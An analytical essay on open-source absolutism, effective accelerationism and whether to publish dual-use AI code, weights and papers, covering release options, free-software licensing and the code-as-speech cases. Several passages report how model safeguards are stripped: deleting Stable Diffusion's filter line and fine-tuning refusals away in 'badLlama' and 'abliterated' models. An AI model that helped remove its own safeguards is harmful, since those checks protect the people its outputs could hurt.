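# Open-source absolutism, effective accelerationism and the publication of dual-use AI code

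## What publishing AI code means and what choices a publisher has

Dual-use AI code is software, model weights or methods that can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A publisher has to decide whether to release it, in what form, and to whom. Open-source absolutism is the view that anyone should be free to use code for any purpose, even if it could be misused. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want technological progress, especially in AI, to go as fast as possible. Opponents of both think developers should withhold some work, at least temporarily.

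Face-swapping software is a familiar example of dual use. A film editor can use it to put an actor's face on a stunt double, but anyone can also use it to put a stranger's face into pornography. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites open-source deepfake software as a case where harm proved difficult to manage after release. A program that finds flaws in other software can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that security experts are concerned about Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds such flaws. A model that designs molecules can propose medicines, but Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that standard pharmaceutical tools can also help design chemical weapons. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites that result as a warning that a model can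 be dangerous without being general-purpose or especially advanced.

### The things a developer can publish

Ordinary software consists mainly of source code, the text that programmers write and computers execute. An AI system has more parts, and a developer can release each separately. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that each part has its own degree of openness, so calling a whole system "open" or "closed" hides most of the developer's choices.

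Inference code runs a finished model, taking in a request and returning an answer. It is of little use alone, and it is easy to replace because outside developers can write their own version or have a chatbot write it. Safety filters are often part of this code, so, as Seger and colleagues report, a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting a single line.

Training code builds a model from data, so anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can make the model afresh. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10–100 million, which excluded nearly everyone but large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups. But the cost of matching a given model falls over time. They cite estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that by September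 2022 an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000. A developer who publishes the training code but withholds the trained model therefore only delays others from reproducing it.

Publishing training data lets outsiders study what went into a model, but the data itself can be harmful. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset.

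Most of the dispute concerns weights, the billions of numbers that store what a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the code that defines its structure) can run the model privately and cheaply, because the developer has already paid for the training. But they cannot easily rebuild it on different foundations. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares the attempt to taking a cake apart to find out how the baker made it.

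Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples to adjust its weights for a particular task. It costs far less than the original training, and it can teach a model to write lyrics in one songwriter's style or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

People also publish these altered versions. One descendant of Meta's Llama models, "badLlama", has none of the original safeguards, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals have been removed. Peter Garraghan, who founded a company that sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.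 He has an interest in the claim, but the Hugging Face count is consistent with it. Developers who release weights should assume that someone will make a version without refusals.

Agent software wraps a model in a program that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. The recipient still has to supply a model. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company can cut the agent off, but nobody can do so once the recipient is running the model from downloaded weights.

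Finally, a paper explains a method. A competent team can use it to avoid dead ends, but much of what makes training succeed is tacit knowledge that stays with the engineers who did it. A reader without computing power gains little from the paper.

### Free software, open source and open weights

The free software movement means "free" as in free speech. Users may run a program for any purpose, which is called Freedom 0, and may also study, change and share it. The term "open source" dates from 1998 and was coined partly because newcomers took "free" to mean free of charge, as RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* recounts. The two terms cover nearly the same software, and neither allows limits on who may use it or for what purpose.

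"Open weights" is a less demanding term than "open source". It usually describes any trained model whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not the training code and data are public. Meta has called Llama open source, but it is only an open-weight model, because Meta withholds the training data, forbids certain uses, and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence.

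People disagree about what counts as open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to publish the code, the parameters, all the training data it can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition found that two research models, Pythia and OLMo, met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the data, and that compulsory disclosure would shut open source out of fields such as medicine. Schneier has a point about independent scrutiny, but the dispute matters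 much less for misuse, because a model's dangerous capabilities come with its parameters, which developers would publish under either definition.

Governments have since tried to tidy the vocabulary. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) proposed four labels:

- Open Source AI with Open Data: all code, data and weights, under open-source licences.
- Open Source AI: full training code and weights, with some room to leave out data.
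- Open Weights: weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence.
- Weights Available: the same files, under a licence that restricts use.

This makes "open weights" narrower than in ordinary usage, since Llama would fall under the last label. Of the 40 models in RedMonk's sample that were not closed, half were Open Weights and half Weights Available, so none reached either of the upper two labels. Fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo exist, but RedMonk left them out because they do not compete with the leading ones. In 2026, arguments about "open-source AI" are nearly always about weights.

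### From full release to silence

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Weights are an ordinary file, usually under 256 gigabytes when Seger and colleagues wrote, and a copy works exactly as well as the original without contacting the developer. Microsoft's letter in defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories include OpenAI, EleutherAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and did not sign, makes the same point in his reply. A developer that withholds weights today can still publish them next year, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. That is some reason to wait, though waiting also means that people who could put the model to good use go without it.

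In a full release, the developer puts code, data, weights and documentation online for anyone to download, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its language model GPT-J. If the release turns out to have a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

A use-restricted licence leaves the files just as available but forbids listed uses. The publisher can tighten the terms of its next model or take a known violator to court, but the copies keep working. Seger and colleagues think breaches are hard to track once anyone can download the model, and doubt that a licence would deter someone planning serious harm.

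A developer can stage a release by model size or by kind of access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers a model through its own servers, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that little systemic risk remains. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would start earlier, with research papers. A developer can stop before any stage, but it cannot take back what people have already downloaded. It also does not fully control the timing. According to Solaiman, the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first let people use the model on its servers.

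A developer may instead remove dangerous material, such as work on making viruses more transmissible, from the training data, and then publish a model that never learned it. The developer still can't recall the weights after publication, and can remove anything the filtering missed only from the next version. Recipients can also teach the model the missing material by fine-tuning, but this is harder than deleting a filter because it requires suitable data, computing power and skill. Amodei mentions research on modular training, by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio, as another possible way to make open weights safer.

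Structured access keeps the weights on the developer's machines. People use the model through a website or an API, which lets their programs send it requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes the developer's powers as enforcing rules, monitoring use and revoking access. Much is reversible under this arrangement, because the developer can ban one account, repair the model for all users at once, or switch it off. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of a closed system. But a developer cannot take back answers that users have already received. Users also share passwords, and rival developers can collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own, a practice called distillation.

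Giving the weights only to approved people protects them much less than keeping them private. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights were on the public internet a week later.

A developer can also publish a paper without code and release the code later, though it can't undo the disclosure of the method. The remaining choice is to disclose nothing. In the most extreme case, as Solaiman puts it, nobody outside a select group knows the system exists. This keeps every other option open unless someone steals or leaks the work, but it also prevents outsiders from examining it.

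### Openness and speed

"Absolutism" is mainly a critics' label, and few people hold the view without exception. Mark Zuckerberg was for years the most prominent corporate champion of open models, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted by Nobel and colleagues). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people who want today's models open may oppose opening more dangerous ones later.

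People who would publish nearly everything and people who would accelerate everything are often allies, since both dislike licensing regimes and gatekeepers. But the first group is concerned with who gets a copy, and the second with how quickly the technology should advance. Both questions came up in July 2026. Willison (2026) discusses the open-weights letter alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed four days later. OpenAI signed the letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement.

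People and institutions occupy all four combinations. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist quoted by CSET, opposes requiring licences for large models because this would impede open-source development and "dramatically slow down innovation". BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, built its language model BLOOM in the open, with working groups on topics from the dataset to the carbon footprint, but attached a licence that forbids certain uses. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that open-sourcing AI is "just not wise", as quoted in Air Street Press' *The case for open source AI*. He too signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A year later it was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI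 ban* (2026).

| | Fast | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Andrew Ng: no licensing of large models (CSET) | BigScience: public development, restricted uses (Solaiman; Open Source Initiative) |
| **Closed** | Trump administration, mid-2026: win the race, consider action against open models (Nobel and colleagues; Axios) | Ilya Sutskever: open-sourcing is unwise, the frontier needs pacing (Air Street Press; Willison) |

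Some of these placements are firmer than others. The administration's is the weakest, because it was only considering measures, mainly with Chinese models in mind, and its own 2025 plan had encouraged open models. BigScience's placement rests on its caution about how models are used, and it took no position on how fast the field should move. Ng dislikes licences, but that does not make him a member of e/acc.

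## The open-source absolutist case for publishing without conditions

The case for publishing without conditions starts from what people may do with a program once they have a copy. Later arguments build on the definition of free software by the GNU Project, which the programmer Richard Stallman began in 1984 to write an operating system that its users would control. The project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms, numbered 0 to 3, and Freedom 1 covers studying and changing the program. Around 1990 the list had only three, numbered from 1. The project then realised that it had to state the freedom to run the program, and numbered it 0 because it considered this freedom more basic than the rest.

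Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run a program for any job without telling the developer what they are doing, because only the user's purpose matters. The freedoms must also be irrevocable for anyone who has done nothing wrong, so a developer alarmed by how some people use a program cannot withdraw permission from everyone else.

But Freedom 0 does not require a program to have any particular function. The GNU Project gives the example of code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs. Such a program is still free, because users can remove the rejection and share the result. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a language model that refuses questions about explosives without infringing Freedom 0, but a licence that forbade users to train the refusals away would infringe Freedom 1.

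### Stallman's case against conditions

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman points out that free software puts nobody above the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free program is still guilty of fraud, so a licence term against fraud would add nothing. He focuses on uses that the law permits or that states engage in themselves, and his main example is torture.

Stallman argues that a licence term against torture would not work, because a licence has force only if the state enforces it. A state that tortures will ignore the licence, and if the developer sues, the courts will dismiss the case as a matter of national security, as US courts have done with suits by torture victims. Terms against private activities might hold up better in court, but he doubts it. Most free licences are based on copyright, and he thinks usage conditions stretch copyright dangerously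 far. He asks whether readers would like books to carry conditions on how they may use the information inside.

Other developers add that conditions burden the wrong people. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) observes that a person already risking prison for breaking into computers will not worry about infringing a copyright licence. But an honest employee who reads "no hacking" has to ask a manager what it means, and the manager will probably ask a lawyer. The developer who blogs as liw thinks such friction will prevent some benign projects from ever being built.

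These points conflict slightly. If honest users obey conditions so carefully that they give up good projects, some lawful companies would presumably give up harmful ones too. The argument from enforcement is strong for criminals and governments but weaker for everyone else.

Stallman also expects conditions to multiply, because people disagree about ethics. The animal rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spine, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He also isn't a pacifist, and has encouraged armies to adopt free software because they can check it for back doors. If every author could impose a personal code, he writes, one program would process any vegetable except spinach and another would process only spinach. An operating system links hundreds of components, so users would have to check many licences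 before each task, and he predicts that most of them would go back to proprietary software. This argument is persuasive for a system built from the work of thousands of strangers, but less so for an AI model, since a person often runs one set of weights under one licence.

Stallman's last reason would apply even if conditions worked perfectly. Setting conditions gives an author power over what other people do, and Stallman thinks nobody should gain that power just by writing a program. He compares general software to a pen. People will write horrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but he says the maker "must not have the power to control people's activities through their pens".

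### Clauses 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has the same rule but talks less about power. Its definition began as the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), published by the Initiative, gives official reasons for its clauses. Clause 5 bars licences from discriminating against any person or group, and clause 6 bars them from restricting use "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research.

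In 2005 someone asked on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list whether a licence could forbid use in systems deliberately designed to cause death, injury or environmental damage. Prodromou (2005), in *restricting the use of open source software*, replied that the Open Source Definition has separate clauses because clause 5 stops licences from excluding people for who they are, while clause 6 stops them from excluding people for what they do. A licence that let soldiers use the software but forbade lethal uses would satisfy clause 5 and break clause 6.

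The official reasons for clauses 5 and 6 are practical. Clause 5 exists because a project benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute, and clause 6 exists mainly to prevent licence terms that keep businesses out. Neither reason has much to do with weapons or crime, and someone could accept both and still want an exception for a really dangerous use.

*The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) gives a better argument for having no exceptions. Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, recalls a University of California at Berkeley licence that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. He calls this a laudable sentiment under apartheid. But the restriction outlasted apartheid, because anyone who had built on the program had to pass the same term on. Perens also wants software to be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organisation,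 and would leave the abortion debate to Congress. He relies on criminal law to address fears that criminals will modify a program.

The Open Source Initiative's published answers to common questions tell authors that they can't keep "evil people" from using their programs: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Some developers accept this knowing the harm their software can do. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) draws on interviews with people building an open-source deepfake tool. Most deepfakes online are pornography made without the consent of the women in it, and one of the developers acknowledged that they couldn't stop uses they disagreed with.

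### What an author may still refuse

None of these texts requires anyone to publish. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman writes that a programmer who keeps a program for private use misses an opportunity to do good but wrongs nobody. He demands that every copy released carry the four freedoms. Programmers can also follow their conscience when they decide what a program will do. In his essay on Freedom 0, Stallman says they need not write features that lend themselves particularly to activities they disapprove of.

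Stallman objects to services that do a user's computing on someone else's server, such as online translation, because the server's operator controls the work. A chatbot that people reach through a company's website fits that description. His standard therefore has the odd result that a company does wrong if it offers a dangerous model through a carefully monitored API, but not if it builds the same model and keeps it to itself. Most people who worry about misuse would find the API at least defensible.

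Another GNU Project essay comes closer to absolutism. It compares American enforcement of software copyright with the Soviet Union's control of copying, and concludes that any attempt to block the sharing of information, whatever the motive, leads to the same harsh methods. But this is an argument against stopping people from sharing what they already have, and an author can keep a program private without policing anyone. Absolutists need a further claim to get from "published code should carry no conditions" to "anyone may publish any code", and they found one in American free speech law.

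### The export rules on cryptography

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence. Under the rules, putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. The government opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), for publishing encryption software online, but never charged him.

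Daniel Bernstein came up against the same rules as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in under four printed pages of source code, and in instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these. Snuffle was partly a protest against the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool that turns data into a fixed-size fingerprint. Bernstein wanted to show how easily anyone could build an encryption system around one. After he sued in February 1995, the department conceded that it did not restrict the paper.

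Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the result by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech therefore protected his code against a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless they have strict safeguards, and the export licensing rules had hardly any. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

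The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. More importantly, the majority reasoned that a little functionality did not strip expression of the protection it would otherwise have. The judges observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government the power to license speech.

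The judges kept their ruling narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive", they wrote, adding that much of it surely is not. They expressed no opinion on object code. They also said a government may be able to stop a publication that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but nobody had claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought his colleagues had overlooked that most people who download encryption source code want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing the code. A few keystrokes turn it into a working encryption program. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules wrongly restricted his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

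The majority's opinion stood for less than five months. Most of the Ninth Circuit's active judges then voted to have a larger panel rehear the case, and their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, as *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts, and the case went back to the district court. The government had meanwhile relaxed its rules. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that the judge dismissed the claim against the Commerce Department in July 2003 because Bernstein could not show that the government was likely to use the new rules against him. Bernstein (2003) wrote in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that the judge dismissed the rest of the case in October, relying on official promises not to enforce several of the rules, and never decided whether they were constitutional.

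The case is nevertheless famous for establishing that code is speech, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, summarises it that way in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. That is a fair account of what two judges thought, but their opinion was withdrawn and does not bind any court.

The other appeals court ruling is a sounder precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students. Officials told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version containing the controlled code. A district judge ruled against him on the grounds that encryption source code is "inherently functional".

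In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges reversed this decision. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They said a court should then consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it, and national security can outweigh free speech. The judges did not decide whether it did in this case, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the amended rules.

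So the two opinions protected source code, but neither gave anyone an unconditional right to publish it.

### Whether the reasoning covers model weights

Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code, but nobody reads billions of parameters to learn an idea. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this ground that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. That would make them closer to object code, whose status the Bernstein judges left undecided. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

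Supporters of protection could reply that reading is too narrow a test. Researchers exchange weights to study them, and Bernstein won partly because he produced expert evidence of how his field used source code, while the government produced none to the contrary. But this may only show that weights are worth studying. Biologists also exchange bacterial samples to study them, even though the samples don't express anything.

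They might also borrow the GNU Project's definition of source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. People who adapt a trained model usually change its weights directly, so weights arguably qualify. That would help settle whether a model is open source, but it offers much less support for a claim about speech, because a form that is easy to modify may still convey nothing to a reader.

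A more promising argument rests on people's use of models to write. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the resulting text. A government that banned printing presses would plainly restrict speech, even though a press expresses no opinion. The Ninth Circuit judges similarly remarked that limits on encryption might affect the rights of everyone who would use it to communicate privately. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. He thinks it should count for a lot that the technology is a language model. He also wants his allies to stop relying on the slogan "code is speech", and expects national security to make the cases difficult.

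Even if weights express nothing, a government might not be free to license their release however it likes. Mark and Scher, who seek lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, nonetheless classify a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to a US government inquiry into open weights, the Abundance Institute argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the same inquiry more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its measures to satisfy the First Amendment.

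The law is unsettled, and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) still treats the status of weights as a question to investigate. Rozenshtein has the stronger argument on whether weights are like source code. If the two encryption opinions are any guide, a narrow restriction on weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving, provided it had clear criteria, deadlines, access to a court and evidence of real harm. A broad system that also required licences for research papers and training code would be much less likely to survive, because people write those to be read.

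### The argument in numbered steps

Constitutional rights restrain the state. They don't settle whether a developer who is free to publish something ought to do so, and that is the question a publisher has to answer. Absolutists who want an answer from the texts on licensing and speech could argue as follows:

1. Code is a general means. People can use the same program for purposes that its author never imagined, both good and bad.
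2. An author who attaches conditions to code controls the conduct of people who had no say in them.
3. Public law is the proper limit on harmful conduct, and it already applies to whatever people do with a program.
4. Conditions hardly restrain criminals and states, and they burden people who mean well.
5. So an author who publishes code should attach no conditions on who may use it or for what (from 1 to 4).
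6. Publishing code is a form of expression, and people may express themselves whatever others go on to do as a result.
7. So anyone may publish any code without conditions, whatever follows (from 5 and 6).

Stallman and the Open Source Initiative argue for the first five steps. These steps make a good case about general-purpose software, although step 3 assumes that the law can find the culprit and that punishment afterwards is enough. The rest of the argument depends on step 6, which goes well beyond what the courts accepted. The judges in both encryption cases agreed that publishing source code can be expression, but also acknowledged that sufficiently serious consequences can justify stopping it.

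The rights-based version of the case concludes only that developers are permitted to publish, so someone who holds it has no grounds to object to a developer who prefers to publish nothing. It also doesn't depend on evidence about how releases turn out.

The version based on results keeps the first five steps and replaces the last two. Its supporters claim that, across all the code people might publish, openness does more good than any workable practice of holding some of it back, and they conclude that people should publish. They can therefore criticise a developer who withholds code, but they have to show that openness works out best. The Open Source Initiative defends clauses 5 and 6 by their results, and its founders regarded software freedom as a practical matter more than an ideological one. Microsoft's open-weights letter also argues from results, promising more opportunity, stronger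 competition and continued American leadership in technology. Stallman uses both kinds of argument. He predicts that conditions would drive users to proprietary software, but he also says that "advantages" is too weak a word for what free software offers, because living without freedom is oppression.

### A program with no good use

The two versions usually recommend the same thing, because most software does far more good than harm. They differ on a program that does only harm. Suppose a programmer writes forty lines of code that shut down every insulin pump of a certain make within radio range. The manufacturer already knows about the flaw and cannot repair the pumps that patients are wearing, so the usual defence of publishing security flaws, that it leads to fixes, does not apply. The program has no practical use except to hurt those patients.

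Stallman's principles let the programmer keep the program private. The comparison with a pen covers things that are "generally useful", which this program is not, and no one is ever owed a copy. But any reason to withhold it must come from outside Freedom 0, presumably from the ordinary duty not to help people kill. Once the program is published, Stallman's principles allow no exception to Freedom 0. A licence that said "not for use on patients" would not stop a murderer, and Stallman would also consider it improper.

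Someone who believes that publication is permissible whatever its consequences cannot make an exception, since only the consequences could justify one. They can still say that a programmer has a right to publish but would be wrong to use it. This position is coherent, and many people hold it about hateful speech. But the right then means only that nobody may interfere, which leaves open whether the programmer should publish.

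Absolutists could instead limit the right to code that expresses something, but these forty lines would qualify. A specialist who read them would learn exactly how the flaw works, so they are as expressive as Snuffle. The compiled program would have a weaker claim to protection, yet it does the same harm, and anyone can produce it from the readable version in a moment. A test based on expression separates two forms of the same weapon without helping to decide whether either should be available. The Sixth Circuit could make an exception only because its test lets a judge weigh harm against speech, which an absolute right does not allow.

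The version based on results allows the exception, because publishing the pump program would do no good and might kill someone, so the programmer should delete it. A supporter of this version might still prefer a strict rule to judging each case because they think people judge badly and exceptions spread. The history of encryption gives this some support, since the State Department initially told a student that he needed an export licence for an academic paper. That is a good reason to distrust officials with open-ended powers, but a poor reason for a programmer to ignore what they know about their own forty lines, because deleting a file restricts nobody else. A rule against publishing code with no practical good use would also sacrifice very little, since by definition nobody needs such code.

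Few real releases are as simple as the pump program, though a model fine-tuned only to design poisons would come close. General-purpose weights are far more like Stallman's pen, and the exception for the pump program does not automatically extend to them. But anyone who makes that exception because of the program's consequences has accepted that consequences matter, and needs to estimate them for general-purpose weights too, where the good and the harm are both large and much harder to measure.

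## The effective accelerationist case for speed and openness

Effective accelerationists judge publication by its results, and consider larger results than most publishers do. They conclude from a theory of how life and civilisation grow that technology should advance as fast as possible. Their case for publishing code rests on that conclusion and several other assumptions.

### From a joke on Twitter to Andreessen's essays

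Effective accelerationism began in late-night audio conversations on Twitter among pseudonymous users, including Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a later conversation, bayeslord recalls talking to five or ten people at three or four in the morning. Beff Jezos and bayeslord both disliked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The name "effective accelerationism" was a joke at effective altruism's expense.

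Bayeslord was also seriously worried about surveillance, and told the audience, "I just don't want to live in a panopticon." *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2019, argues that if some future invention makes it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, the world might need extensive surveillance and some form of global government to survive. Bostrom did not claim to know that such an invention is coming, but bayeslord feared that people with growing influence over AI policy were moving towards his remedy.

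*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Jezos launched e/acc with a tweet in May 2022. Four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter about it the same month. In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the fullest statement of the theory, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware.

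The founders drew much from Nick Land, a British philosopher who described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society as technology speeds up. The *Notes* credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But Land expected the process to dissolve existing society and perhaps humanity, while the founders of e/acc promise that civilisation will flourish.

The investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In the 2023 conversation he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. That June he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he argued that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can and that open-source AI should spread freely. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and he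 named Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen argues mainly from economic growth, so a reader can agree with him and still reject the physics Verdon relies on.

### From thermodynamics to capitalism

The argument in the *Notes* starts with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that when an outside source keeps pushing energy through matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. Living things take in free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. They turn it into waste heat, which increases the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of their surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

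The exponential comes from a real result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In a simple case, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is a constant. A process that releases a lot of heat is extremely unlikely to reverse, which is why a burnt log never reassembles. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, so it can't be used to work out whether a growing civilisation is more likely than a stable one. England needed further assumptions to predict which arrangements of matter would form, and his theory remains a hypothesis about some systems.

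Verdon is far more confident. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he claims that according to physics the "future is going to be better and grander statistically". But the formula does not measure whether a future is better, and a forest fire also dissipates energy quickly. Verdon could answer that a civilisation spreading to other planets would eventually use far more energy than any fire, but physics does not guarantee that such a civilisation will exist.

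The *Notes* then treat evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, since organisms that copy themselves well consume more free energy. Intelligence allows faster adaptation because an animal can find useful patterns within its lifetime. People also form companies and states, which Jezos and bayeslord call "meta-organisms". In a market, these groups compete for resources, which move towards the groups that other people find useful. If hospitals will pay more for software that reads scans, programmers move into that work without a government order. Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism intelligent in the sense that it gathers information and redirects effort.

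This is a reasonable description of what prices do, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. But prices reflect what buyers want and can afford. When a stalker buys face-swapping software, the purchase adds to demand for it, and the person whose face the stalker uses has no part in the sale.

### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord argue that competition should include many different approaches, citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their summary, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves, and variance measures how far individuals differ from the average.

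Take 200 organisms that copy themselves exactly. Half belong to type A, with a fitness of 1.0, and half to type B, with a fitness of 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The next generation has 100 As and 120 Bs, so type B has grown from 50% of the population to about 54.5%, and mean fitness has risen to about 1.109. The theorem gives the same increase:

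rise in mean fitness = variance / mean fitness = 0.01 / 1.1 ≈ 0.009

If the two types had fitness 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would still be 1.1, but the variance would be 0.04 and the rise would be four times as large. If every organism were identical, selection would not raise the mean at all. Verdon applies this to AI in diyhpl.us's transcript. He accepts that more variance brings more potential for harm as well as benefit, and tells developers to "stop neutering your models".

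But adding something worse can also increase variance. Suppose type B stays at 1.2 and a new type with fitness 0.8 replaces type A. The variance is again 0.04, and mean fitness rises from 1.0 to 1.04 in one generation. The original population had a higher mean fitness than that before selection started. Selection also reduces variance. As type B takes over, mean fitness stops rising near 1.2 until a new type appears.

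The calculation assumes that offspring inherit their parents' fitness, that the fitness of each type stays constant, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out. In species that reproduce sexually, only the part of the variance that passes reliably from parents to offspring counts. Fisher's own claim covered only the contribution of natural selection, and he recognised that a worsening environment could lower average fitness at the same time.

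Companies and AI models fit these assumptions badly. A business method that works in one market may fail in another, and a new technology changes the conditions of competition for everyone. The theorem is at best an analogy for the sensible idea that people learn more by trying several things than by trying one.

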